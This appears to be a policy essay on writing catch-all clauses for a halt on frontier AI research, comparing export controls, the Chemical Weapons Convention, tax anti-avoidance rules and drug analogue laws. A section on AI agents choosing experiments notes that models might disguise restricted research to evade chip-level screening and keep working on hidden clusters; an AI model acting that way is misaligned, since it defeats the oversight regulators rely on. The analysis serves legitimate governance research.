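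The November rule adds a new end-use clause, section 744.24. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing to a company that is based in China, Macau or another embargoed place, or has a parent there. The rule sets the amount at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, and 10²⁶ in about four years, at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

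Section 744.24 is easier to apply than the guidance of May 2025 because nobody has to predict what the finished model will do. A supplier can ask a data centre who its customers are, who owns them and how much computing they rent. The clause counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to evade by dividing a large cluster into small ones. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

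One exception to the licence requirement still depends on purpose. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. A company could call a cluster a recommender system and then train other models on it, so someone would have to check what the chips are used for.

The new clause also narrows a gap that BIS itself created. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent them in another country. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose was to stop such arrangements.

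### How well the clauses work

Few figures show how often the clauses are applied. In its 2004 proposal, BIS counted 149 businesses and other organisations that had applied in 2003 for licences they needed because of what they knew about a use or user. It reported 21 convictions and 34 settlements for breaches of its export rules in fiscal year 2003, but those totals include ordinary violations of the control list. Neither count includes sales that companies gave up because of a red flag, or forbidden sales that nobody noticed. The figures therefore don't show whether the clauses deter many dangerous exports or miss many.

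In July 2025 the American software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had bought the tools under another name, and some Cadence employees had hidden the real customer from colleagues. Internal records helped show what those employees knew, which would be difficult to prove at a company that kept fewer records.

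It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. When BIS accused the company Amplifier Research of acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog objected that the regulations do not explain when a company knows something, or whether it knows everything its employees know. Under BIS guidance, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, but the guidance also states that it does not change or interpret the regulations. In another case, GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip-off could prove knowledge if the recipient might never have read it.

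Even a large manufacturer with much to lose may fail to spot a disguised customer. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese designer, Sophgo, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a processor from Huawei, a company TSMC could not legally supply. In January 2025 BIS adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are subject to the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise. BIS therefore does not have to prove what a manufacturer knew. The November 2026 rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

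For some destinations, BIS no longer makes the licence requirement depend on what the exporter knows. Since November it has required a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A smuggler can no longer avoid the requirement by hiding the true customer from the exporter, but a Malaysian university that has never dealt with China now has to wait for a licence.

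BIS also expects more of exporters than it used to. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025), an official told companies that BIS would seek heavier penalties where red flags were present or an exporter had not checked properly.

Many exporters would rather have a list of forbidden customers. In 2024 BIS proposed that its controls on support by Americans cover more foreign military, intelligence and security bodies, and it received about 70 comments. Tongele and colleagues report that several asked BIS to restrict only support for organisations named on the Entity List, and that BIS was still reviewing the comments. A list would let an engineer check a customer's name in minutes, but an organisation can form a new company faster than officials can identify and list it. BIS also warns exporters that its separate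 list of military users, which has 57 entries, all in China, is incomplete.

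## Writing a catch-all clause for AI research

End-use rules are harder to apply to AI research than to physical goods. With a vacuum pump, officials can identify the item, the customer and the day it leaves the country. A new way of training language models may be a proof or ten lines of code. It needs no customer, since anyone who reads it can use it, and it can spread gradually through a conversation, a conference talk and a draft posted online.

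The closest model for a research ban is section 744.6, which restricts what Americans may do to help foreign weapons programmes. It currently requires a licence for "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a programme (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*). "May assist" is tolerable for nuclear explosives because few jobs could help anyone build one. But nearly every machine-learning researcher knows their work may help someone train a better model, so the same words in an AI law would ban most of the field.

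A catch-all clause for research needs a narrow trigger, the fact that brings unlisted work under the ban. The trigger could be the researcher's purpose, the foreseeable effect of the work, or a notice from the regulator. Export controls apply when goods are shipped, so the drafter also has to choose an equivalent moment for research, such as the start of an experiment, its repetition at a larger scale, publication, or first use in a training run. The red flags used in export control are easier to adapt. For example, an inspector could reasonably question a team that says it is studying proteins but tests every version of its method on English text.

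### The exemption for open research

American export controls mostly exempt open science. eCFR's *Published* exempts technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. A manuscript counts as published when its author sends it to a journal, a foreign co-author or a conference organiser in the hope of making it public. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* also exempts results that researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. If a company later decides to keep such a result to itself, the controls can then apply.

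In a halt on AI research, these exemptions would protect the wrong work. A laboratory could post a better training method online for every developer to copy without permission, but might need permission if it kept the method secret. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead forbids states to help with prohibited research by funding, teaching or publishing it. The list of forbidden help is long because people can spread a project over several countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

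American law already controls some files even after they are published, including certain encryption software and files for making guns that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly. An AI law could similarly control ready-to-run training code but not scientific papers. That would achieve little, however, because AI agents can turn a clear description of a method into working code.

The exemptions are also narrower for weapons. Section 744.6 excludes published information and fundamental research from its restrictions on helping China make advanced chips, but not from its main ban on supporting weapons of mass destruction. Britain similarly exempts basic research only if nobody has concerns about its end use, user or destination, according to *Export controls applying to academic research*, guidance from the government's Export Control Joint Unit. The University of Cambridge tells its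 researchers that the exemptions do not apply to end-use controls on weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the United States, Britain also treats a controlled manuscript as unpublished until the public can read it, so an author who sends one abroad for peer review needs a licence.

Federal policy is a further obstacle to restricting research that the American government pays for. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies that work together, quotes a policy under which officials should control such research by classifying it and may not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it. Congress could pass such a statute for an AI halt, but a ban on publishing private research would also raise the free-speech question that the *Progressive* case left open.

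### Purpose, and the example of chemical weapons

A clause based on purpose might read:

> No person shall conduct research for the purpose of making general-purpose AI systems more capable or cheaper to train.

A prosecutor would have to prove why the researcher did the work. Grant applications, messages between colleagues and the choice of tests would be evidence. A company that had announced its plan to build superintelligence would be easy to convict, but one that gave a medical reason would be much harder to convict. A company could also hire contractors without telling them what their work was for, so none of them would have the forbidden purpose.

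The clause would not apply to a mathematician who cares only about a theorem, even if the theorem halved the cost of training. But other honest researchers would have to keep records of their reasons, and they might stop speculating in writing about how their methods could help language models. A student who admitted wondering whether a trick would improve models would be in more trouble than a company with a prepared cover story.

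The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better-developed purpose test. Article II treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A factory that says it makes pesticide therefore can't rely on the exception if it holds far more of a nerve-agent ingredient than it needs to make the pesticide.

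A drafter could make the AI clause harder to evade with a similar check:

> A stated purpose is no defence if the models, data or amount of computing used are inconsistent with it.

A genuine hospital project would test its method on patients' notes. A team that instead measured the method's performance on web text at five model sizes would need to explain why. The convention also covers plants that can make an unlisted chemical with weapons potential if a country has no peaceful use for more than a tonne of it a year. The AI equivalent would be a training method that helps only in runs too large to be legal.

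The convention's three lists, called schedules, serve mainly to organise declarations and inspections. Schedule 1, the strictest, contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. When the treaty opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 left out the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept quiet because they did not want to expose their intelligence sources or tell other countries about a new class of poison. An AI regulator who listed an unpublished training method would face the same difficulty, because the entry would have to describe the method.

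In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Chemistry World points out that the attack broke the convention even though the poison was not then on any schedule. The use of chlorine in Syria also broke it, and chlorine was unlisted too. Chlorine has many legitimate uses, so banning the substance itself would have been absurd. The treaty's purpose test forbids using it as a weapon but still allows it for water treatment.

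Updating the schedules took longer. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia made a competing proposal and then objected to theirs, and the member states agreed only after Russia dropped part of its proposal. On 27 November 2019 they adopted both proposals, one of them in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The new entries took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. States then had to declare facilities working with these chemicals and open them to inspectors, except for laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine.

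The new entries still left gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended adding another Novichok family and many related agents. The nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 resembled the new entries but matched none of them, according to the OPCW's analysis. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to carry out a general ban, and urges states to reaffirm the purpose test.

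This is good evidence that a purpose test can cover inventions its drafters did not list, but weaker evidence that the test would work for AI research. Poison in a perfume bottle leaves little doubt about its purpose, whereas a training method looks the same in a hospital as in a laboratory trying to build superintelligence. Chemists can also measure toxicity, but no test yet shows whether a method leads toward superintelligence.

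### Effect, and a saving nobody has tested at scale

Drafters can avoid questions of motive by relying on the result:

> No person may conduct research that the person knows, or ought to foresee, will reduce the computation needed to train a general-purpose AI system at frontier scale by 20% or more.

Under this clause, the hospital's and the laboratory's reasons are irrelevant. A prosecutor must prove that the method has the forbidden effect and that the researcher could have foreseen it. Suppose a university group invents an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. It cuts the computation needed to train a small model by 30%, but nobody has tried it on a large one.

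A method that saves 30% makes training 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, times as efficient. The legal limit of 20% corresponds to a factor of 1.25. Suppose the group's experiment took 10¹⁹ operations and the law defines frontier scale as 10²⁴, the draft treaty's ceiling, which is five tenfold increases away. If each tenfold increase multiplies the efficiency factor by *g*, the method is illegal when 1.43 × *g*⁵ is at least 1.25, which means *g* is at least 0.974. The group's work is therefore illegal unless the factor shrinks by more than about 2.6% with each tenfold increase.

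Small experiments can hardly measure a decline this slow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in a model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction errors, can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute. At that ratio, a 2.6% difference in compute corresponds to a 0.13% difference in loss, which slightly imperfect settings could easily hide.

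Research on real optimisers has produced results on both sides of the line. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers with AdamW, the standard choice. The best were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, a saving of about 29%, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion, a saving of 9%. If the training data grew in proportion to the model, the efficiency multiple fell by roughly 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the university's method would fall below the line after about one tenfold increase.

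Qiu and colleagues tested some of the same optimisers and found that they stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain vanished quickly when they adjusted the settings wrongly for larger models, and they suspect that this explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. That is plausible, since they could make the gain disappear themselves. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is still small, but the Chinese model Kimi K2, which has about a trillion, was trained with a variant of one of these optimisers, Muon, so the approach works at that size. Measuring how much computation Muon saved there would require a second training run with AdamW.

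Even the word "computation" matters, because a saving in training text is not the same as a saving in computation. Wen and colleagues mainly counted how much text each optimiser needed, and noted that the extra calculation per step can be kept below 10%. At 10%, a 1.4-fold saving in text becomes a 1.27-fold saving in operations, or 21% fewer operations. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also measures text, and finds that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as Muon over most of a wide range of training lengths.

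Other methods, such as the transformer, become more useful as training grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared an early form of the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Most of the smaller changes they tested saved less than half of the compute, and together these changes helped about equally at every scale they tried. However, their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation.

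On this evidence, the university group cannot know whether its work is legal. If the clause said "will reduce", a prosecutor could not prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, so the group could publish. With "is likely to reduce", the verdict would depend on whether the court found Wen's results or Qiu's more convincing. With "may reduce", the group would be guilty, as would almost anyone who had found a small saving. The drafter could also copy the American missile clause and require a licence whenever a researcher cannot determine the effect.

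The larger test might settle the question, but under the draft treaty a training run close to 10²⁴ operations would need official approval and monitoring, so only the regulator or someone under its supervision could run it. Gundlach and colleagues observe that limits on compute make it harder both to discover which methods improve with scale and to benefit from them. The limits therefore reduce the danger, but they also prevent the courts from getting the evidence they need.

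A better clause would use something the group can measure:

> Anyone who finds that a method saves 10% or more on the official small-scale test must stop work on it, report it, and not publish it without permission.

The group would then know it had to report, because 30% is above 10%, and failing to do so would be the offence. The draft treaty already requires states to set up secure ways of reporting accidental discoveries. Such a test would miss methods that help only at large scale, and a cautious regulator might receive many reports of savings that later disappear.

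People could still manipulate the comparison. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make a widely used version of AdamW twice as fast on a small model. Researchers who want their new method to look impressive have a reason to compare it with a badly tuned baseline. Under an effect trigger, they would instead tune the baseline as well as they could to make their own method look weak. The official test should therefore specify the baseline method and its settings.

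The baseline for comparison should stay fixed as the field advances. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that models using the "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model at a time, appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. If each new method had to be compared only with the one before it, a laboratory could cut the cost of training fivefold through ten successive savings of 15%, none of which would reach the 20% threshold.

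Combining methods raises a similar problem. Two methods that each save 15% would save about 28% together if their effects multiplied. But in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold gave only a 7.9-fold gain together. If the two 15% methods overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, they would save just under 20% together, and a court would have to decide the case on a very small numerical difference.

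### Official notice

A notice trigger leaves the prediction to officials:

> No person shall continue research after receiving a written notice from the regulator that describes it and forbids it.

The prosecutor needs to prove only that the notice arrived, that it described the work and that the person carried on. The university group could develop its optimiser without fear of prosecution until a notice came. It might then lose years of work at once, so the notice should give reasons and the group should be able to appeal.

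A group could respond to a notice by changing the method slightly or by passing it to colleagues who had not received one. The clause should therefore cover substantially similar work and anyone who knowingly takes over the project. No wording can help with projects the regulator has never heard of, and much algorithmic research needs so little hardware that it is easy to miss. Notices also raise the disclosure problem that kept the Novichoks off the schedules, because publishing a notice reveals which method works. If the notice is kept private, every other laboratory remains free to discover and publish the method.

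Under section 744.6, which allows either kind of notice, people who have received no notice must still comply with the general ban. In an AI law, the same rule would bring back the uncertainty that a notice trigger is supposed to remove. If notice were the only trigger, research would be permitted unless a notice covered it.

Researchers should also be able to check whether a project is allowed before they start it. Under the draft treaty, a Research Controls division would answer questions from researchers and organisations about what is restricted, but the draft does not say that they may rely on the answer if officials later change their minds. Adding that protection would create a safe harbour, though it should cover only the project the applicant truthfully described.

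### Borrowing from tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an artificial scheme even if it complies with every specific provision. The United Kingdom adopted one in the Finance Act 2013.

The British rule applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude from the circumstances that obtaining a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. The arrangement must also be abusive, which means that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A court must therefore find that nobody could reasonably defend the arrangement, which is a stricter test than finding it unreasonable. Signs of abuse include contrived steps, an attempt to exploit a gap in the law, and a result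 that conflicts with the law's principles. The tax authority has to prove abuse, and the court must take into account the opinion of an independent advisory panel.

A version for AI research could accompany a negative list:

> The regulator may treat research as listed if avoiding the list was one of its main purposes and no other aim can reasonably explain its design.

A laboratory might develop a forbidden optimiser on protein sequences, where existing methods already work well, and then move it to text. The clause would cover this because the choice of proteins would be a contrived step. It would also cover a company that divided a listed project between three contractors for no practical reason. Biologists who needed a better optimiser for proteins would not be covered, even if it later turned out to work on text.

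Such a rule therefore works well against deliberate relabeling, but it does nothing about dangerous work that nobody disguised. It also works only alongside a list that people might try to get around. A tax authority can repair most of the damage by collecting the unpaid tax, and since 2016 it can add a penalty of 60% of the advantage, but an AI regulator cannot make people forget a published method. The British rule is also civil, and its flexible language would be harder to justify in an offence that carries a long prison sentence. In an AI law it would be better suited to refusing permits, stopping projects and imposing fines.

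### When AI agents choose the experiments

All these rules assume that a person knows what the research is for or what it found, but Scher expects that AI systems may eventually do all AI research. A weather company might tell an agent to improve its forecasts within a fixed budget. Overnight, the agent could run 400 experiments, find a cheaper way to train the forecasting model, test the method on text to check that it works in general, and record the results in a log that nobody opens.

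The purpose trigger would probably not cover this case, because the company wanted better forecasts and the agent, which is not a legal person, cannot commit an offence. The effect trigger as written would probably not cover it either, because no employee knew of the saving or had a particular reason to foresee it. A notice would work if the regulator knew about the experiments, but the regulator is even less likely to hear about them than the company's own staff.

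Export law offers a partial answer in its ban on self-blinding, which BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats for companies that help to train AI models. A company that told its agent to hide inconvenient results would be avoiding knowledge deliberately. One that simply had too many logs to read might not be, so an AI law needs a rule of its own:

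> A person who directs an automated system to choose or run experiments must keep the system's records and is taken to know any result in them one day after the system records it.

The company could comply by having software search the log for savings above the reporting threshold and pause the agent if it finds any. This would take little work, because agents can record every experiment in a form that other programs can read, whereas human researchers may never write down a hunch. The rule would be harsh if the important result were hard to recognise, so it should apply only to what the official test measures. A company that ran a competent search and still missed a result should have a defence.

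The law must also define who "directs" the agent. The weather company chose the goal, but another firm may have built the agent and a third may own the chips. It makes sense to put the main duty on the company that sets the goal and pays for the experiments, because that company can stop them. The developer could have a separate duty to supply agents that keep reliable records, since a customer may be unable to tell whether the records are complete.

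Scher suggests checks that do not depend on the company. Software could screen what AI models read and write on monitored chips for signs of restricted research, or the chips could refuse to run any model the regulator had not approved. Users or models might disguise their work to evade the screening. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the screening would also have to cover nearly all chips. Otherwise, an agent on a hidden cluster could keep experimenting without anyone who could be held legally responsible seeing the results.

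## How lists, analogue clauses and blanket bans fared in drug law

Drug law is probably the best-measured case of people redesigning a product to escape a ban, because police seize the altered drugs, laboratories identify them and hospitals treat the people who take them. Governments have responded by lengthening their lists of banned drugs, banning whole chemical families, banning anything "substantially similar" to a listed drug and, in Britain, banning almost everything that affects the mind.

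### Replacements that arrive before the ban

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made chemicals that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. American shops began selling them around 2008 as "spice" or incense. Most products contained a compound called JWH-018 until the government listed it on 1 March 2011. By then makers had already switched to AM-2201, which was not listed. When Congress listed AM-2201 in July 2012, XLR-11 was already one of the two leading compounds. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024), written on behalf of two convicted sellers, takes this chronology from the testimony of the prosecution's expert. Officials listed XLR-11 in May 2013.

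Officials therefore took sixteen months to list the first replacement and ten more to list the second. The makers lost no time, because they knew each ban was coming. Brisson (2020) describes how overseas chemists, by then mostly in China, watched which substances the United States had listed.

The relatives of fentanyl, an opioid about fifty times as strong as heroin, followed the same pattern. American officials listed acetyl fentanyl in July 2015, butyryl fentanyl in May 2016, furanyl fentanyl in November 2016, acryl fentanyl in July 2017 and cyclopropyl fentanyl in January 2018. All five differ from fentanyl only in a small part of the molecule called the propionyl group, so one sentence covering changes to that group could have banned them all in 2015.

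Nitazenes are a separate family of opioids that a Swiss company invented in the 1950s but never brought to market. The United States listed one of them, isotonitazene, in August 2020. Brorphine, a non-nitazene opioid, was already replacing it, and officials listed brorphine in March 2021.

European countries reported 48 new drugs to the EU drugs agency in 2011 and 101 in 2014, according to figures in the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). The number fell to 51 in 2017. The agency suggests that national laws, Chinese controls and police operations in China may all have helped reduce it, but the counts do not show how much each contributed. A drug that one person tried also counts the same as one that thousands bought. In 2024 the agency counted 47 new drugs, including seven opioids, all nitazenes.

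### Defining a whole family

In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) stopped chasing single fentanyl relatives and temporarily banned the whole family. Congress extended the temporary ban several times, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* recounts, and made it permanent on 16 July 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes:

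- replacing the phenyl ring at one end of the molecule with any other single ring
- attaching certain chemical groups to that end
- attaching certain groups to the piperidine ring in the middle
- replacing the aniline ring with another single ring of the same general type, called aromatic
- replacing the propionyl group with another group of its type, called acyl

The last change covers all five drugs that officials had listed one at a time. Chemists can also combine the changes, so officials could never keep up by listing names. If chemists had just ten options for each change and could combine them freely, they could make 161,050 different relatives (11⁵ − 1). The Attorney General may publish the names of drugs that fit the definition, but a drug that fits is illegal even if it isn't named.

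AI law could define families of methods similarly. An entry might forbid training one model at several sites by exchanging anything learned from the data, in any form and at any interval. This would cover both a laboratory that compresses its updates and one that averages its results every few hundred steps.

Reports of unlisted fentanyl relatives fell by almost 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19, according to the Government Accountability Office. The American ban probably helped, but China also banned the whole family in May 2019, and Mexican groups were taking over the market with ordinary fentanyl. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Fentanyl had been a controlled drug for decades, so its sellers were breaking the law outright and had no need to redesign the drug.

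A family definition also fails when chemists make drugs outside the family, as they did with brorphine. Britain has had to control three generations of synthetic cannabinoids, in 2009, 2013 and December 2016. It banned fourteen nitazenes by name in March 2024 and added a general definition of the family in January 2025. It is too early to tell whether the definition has reduced the supply of nitazenes or pushed makers toward other opioids.

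Broad definitions can obstruct medicine because similar molecules may have opposite effects. Naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, is a slightly modified form of the strong opioid oxymorphone. The British cannabinoid definition of 2016 exempted several compounds with medical uses, but it still caught many others that drug researchers were studying for unrelated reasons. Ministers narrowed the definition in November 2019.

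The HALT Fentanyl Act tries to reduce this burden for research on all drugs in Schedule I, the strictest American list. Scientists already registered to study a Schedule I or II drug may start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after sending a notice. This applies only if one of three federal departments runs or funds the project, or if the drug is cleared for human trials. Scientists without such a registration can send the same notice, and officials then have 45 days to register them or start formal proceedings to refuse them. One registration can cover colleagues at the same institution, as well as several of its sites in the same city or county.

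Congress also protected some projects already under way when a drug is added to Schedule I. A scientist already registered for Schedule I research who applies within 90 days may keep working unless officials move to refuse the application. A similar rule would soften the emergency power in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The Act ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to study fentanyl research within a year, but it contains no estimate of how much research the old rules had prevented.

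### What "substantially similar" means in court

The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 was an earlier attempt to ban new drugs without describing them. Courts must treat an analogue of a listed drug as a Schedule I drug if it is intended for human consumption. The definition of an analogue has three clauses. The first requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The second requires a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, and the third applies when the seller claims or intends such an effect.

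Congress left it unclear whether a drug had to meet more than one clause. An earlier House bill had "and" after the clause on structure, but the final text dropped it. Prosecutors argued that any one clause was enough. Babcock (1992), in *US v Damon S Forbes*, rejected this reading. The judge pointed out that under it, concentrated caffeine would count as an analogue because of its effect, and so would powdered sugar if someone sold it as cocaine. Other courts stated the test differently or declined to settle it, as an appeals court noted in 2004 (FindLaw). By 2015 the government itself accepted that an analogue needs both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether real, claimed or intended.

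The *Forbes* case also showed how hard it is to judge whether two drugs have similar structures. The defendants had sold AET, a former antidepressant that anyone could still order from chemical suppliers. One DEA chemist testified that AET was substantially similar to two listed hallucinogens because all three belong to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist disagreed because AET's amine group did not match theirs. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement. Babcock dismissed the case, finding that the Act gave the defendants no fair warning about AET. Officials put AET on the list by name the following year.

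In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled on what a seller must know to be convicted of supplying an analogue. Stephen McFadden had supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, often under labels such as "not for human consumption". The trial judge's instructions let the jury convict without finding that McFadden knew the powders were illegal or knew anything about their chemistry. The Supreme Court held that the instructions required too little knowledge and sent the case back. According to the opinion on FindLaw, prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what it was, or that the seller knew the features that made it an analogue, even without having heard of the Act.

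Five months later, an appeals court applied this rule to two men who ran a convenience store in Oklahoma. They had offered to let state officers test their incense and to stop selling it until the results came back, but federal prosecutors charged them. The prosecutors had no evidence that the men knew the incense's chemical structure, so they persuaded the trial judge to let the jury infer that knowledge from the incense's effect. In *United States of America v. Iqbal Makkar*, Gorsuch (2015) overturned the convictions because drugs with similar effects can have quite different structures, as aspirin and Tylenol do. The same inference would fail in AI research, where two training methods may each reduce computation by 30% and have nothing else in common.

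The *McFadden* rule would probably protect AI researchers less than it protects shopkeepers. A shopkeeper may not know what is in a packet of incense, but researchers usually know exactly how their own methods work. Under an AI clause modelled on the Analogue Act, prosecutors could easily prove that a researcher knew a method's structure, so the argument would be about its effect at scale.

Gorsuch called the meaning of "substantially similar" an open question, and it has remained difficult. When prosecutors charged two men over XLR-11, experts for both sides agreed that there was no objective scientific standard for comparing it with JWH-018. The judge told the jury to give "substantially similar" its everyday meaning, and the jury convicted. An appeals court upheld the verdict in December 2023. Felman and colleagues claim a scientific consensus that XLR-11 is not an analogue. That claim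 is to be expected from defence lawyers, but the concession by the government's own experts is harder to dismiss. Felman and colleagues also complain that the government does not publish which drugs it considers analogues.

Appeals courts have nevertheless let the Act stand. In a case about the stimulant alpha-PVP, one court held that prosecutors do not need any particular kind of evidence to prove that a drug is an analogue (FindLaw). Another acknowledged that experts can disagree about similarity but rejected a challenge that the defendant had not raised at trial (FindLaw). The clause can therefore survive in court and still leave people unsure what a jury will decide. An AI regulator who wants to ban a method and its close variants would do better to name the features that count, as the fentanyl definition does, than to ban everything "substantially similar".

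### Britain bans everything psychoactive

The Psychoactive Substances Act took effect in the United Kingdom on 26 May 2016. It prohibits making, supplying, importing or exporting, for human consumption, any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act is structured as an allowlist that exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already listed under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Suppliers face up to seven years in prison, but possession for personal use is a crime only in places such as prisons.

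Open sales of these drugs collapsed. Within six months, police had counted 31 closures of "head shops", which had sold the drugs openly, and 332 retailers that had stopped selling them. Many closed or stopped selling before the Act took effect. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in the area had shut before police could deliver a warning letter. Of 104 British websites that police had identified, 68 closed or stopped selling the drugs, 17 said they had moved to the EU, and 19 stayed active at first, though only three of those 19 were still active in August 2017.

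Much of the remaining trade went to street dealers, and Britain remained a leading seller on the dark web, the part of the internet where sites hide their operators. The Home Office compared several measures of use and harm before and after the Act, with "new drugs" here meaning mainly those the Act covered:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–59 in England and Wales who used new drugs in the past year | 244,000 | 143,000 |
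| People aged 16–24 among them | 162,000 | 75,000 |
| Calls to the national poisons service about new drugs | 464 | 143 |
| Adults starting treatment in England who cited new drugs | 2,042 | 1,450 |
| Adults in treatment for new drugs in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Deaths involving new drugs, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving new drugs, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

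The ban applied to the whole country at once, so the Home Office had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the Act reduced use comes from the survey behind the first two rows. The fall came entirely from people who admitted using other illegal drugs, whose use of new drugs dropped from 7.7% to 4.2%. This makes it less likely that people had just become less willing to admit using an illegal drug. Overall drug use did not fall. The survey covers only households, so it misses prisoners and most homeless people, among whom synthetic cannabinoids were a particular problem. Surveys of English schoolchildren found no significant change.

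The changes in the other rows are harder to attribute to the Act. Calls to the poisons service had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before the Act took effect, perhaps because officials were closing shops under older laws. Britain also listed the third generation of synthetic cannabinoids seven months after the Act took effect, which makes later comparisons harder to interpret. Deaths in England and Wales were too few for one year's fall to mean much. In Scotland, the rise came mainly from etizolam, a sedative that many people took with heroin or methadone.

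The Act did not stop chemists from inventing drugs. Forensic laboratories found eight new compounds in Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. The Home Office suggests that makers still wanted to avoid the heavier penalties for listed drugs, or were designing around the laws of other countries. A national ban on AI research could have the same weakness, since researchers abroad would still have reasons to invent new methods. But the variety on sale in Britain shrank. A Welsh testing service identified 128 new drugs in the year before the Act and 73 in the year after, although the separate cannabinoid ban probably explains part of the drop. The remaining drugs seem to have become stronger, as they did in other countries.

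The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims, apart from ending the "cat and mouse" cycle of bans and replacements. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), Transform, a group that campaigns for drug policy reform, called the same findings an admission of "extensive failure". The verdict depends on which aim is considered, because the Act worked well against shops, fairly well against casual use, and hardly at all against use in prisons or the invention of new substances.

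Prosecutors still had to identify each drug. A laboratory had to match a sample to a known reference compound, and an expert had to testify that it was psychoactive. Scottish prosecutions could not begin until May 2017, when evidence that met Scotland's stricter rules of proof became available. By the time of the review, prosecutors in England, Wales and Scotland had brought 272 cases and won 183 convictions. In 2017, prosecutors in England and Wales brought 215 prosecutions under the Act and about 42,000 under the older law. The Home Office could not say whether convictions were easy to obtain.

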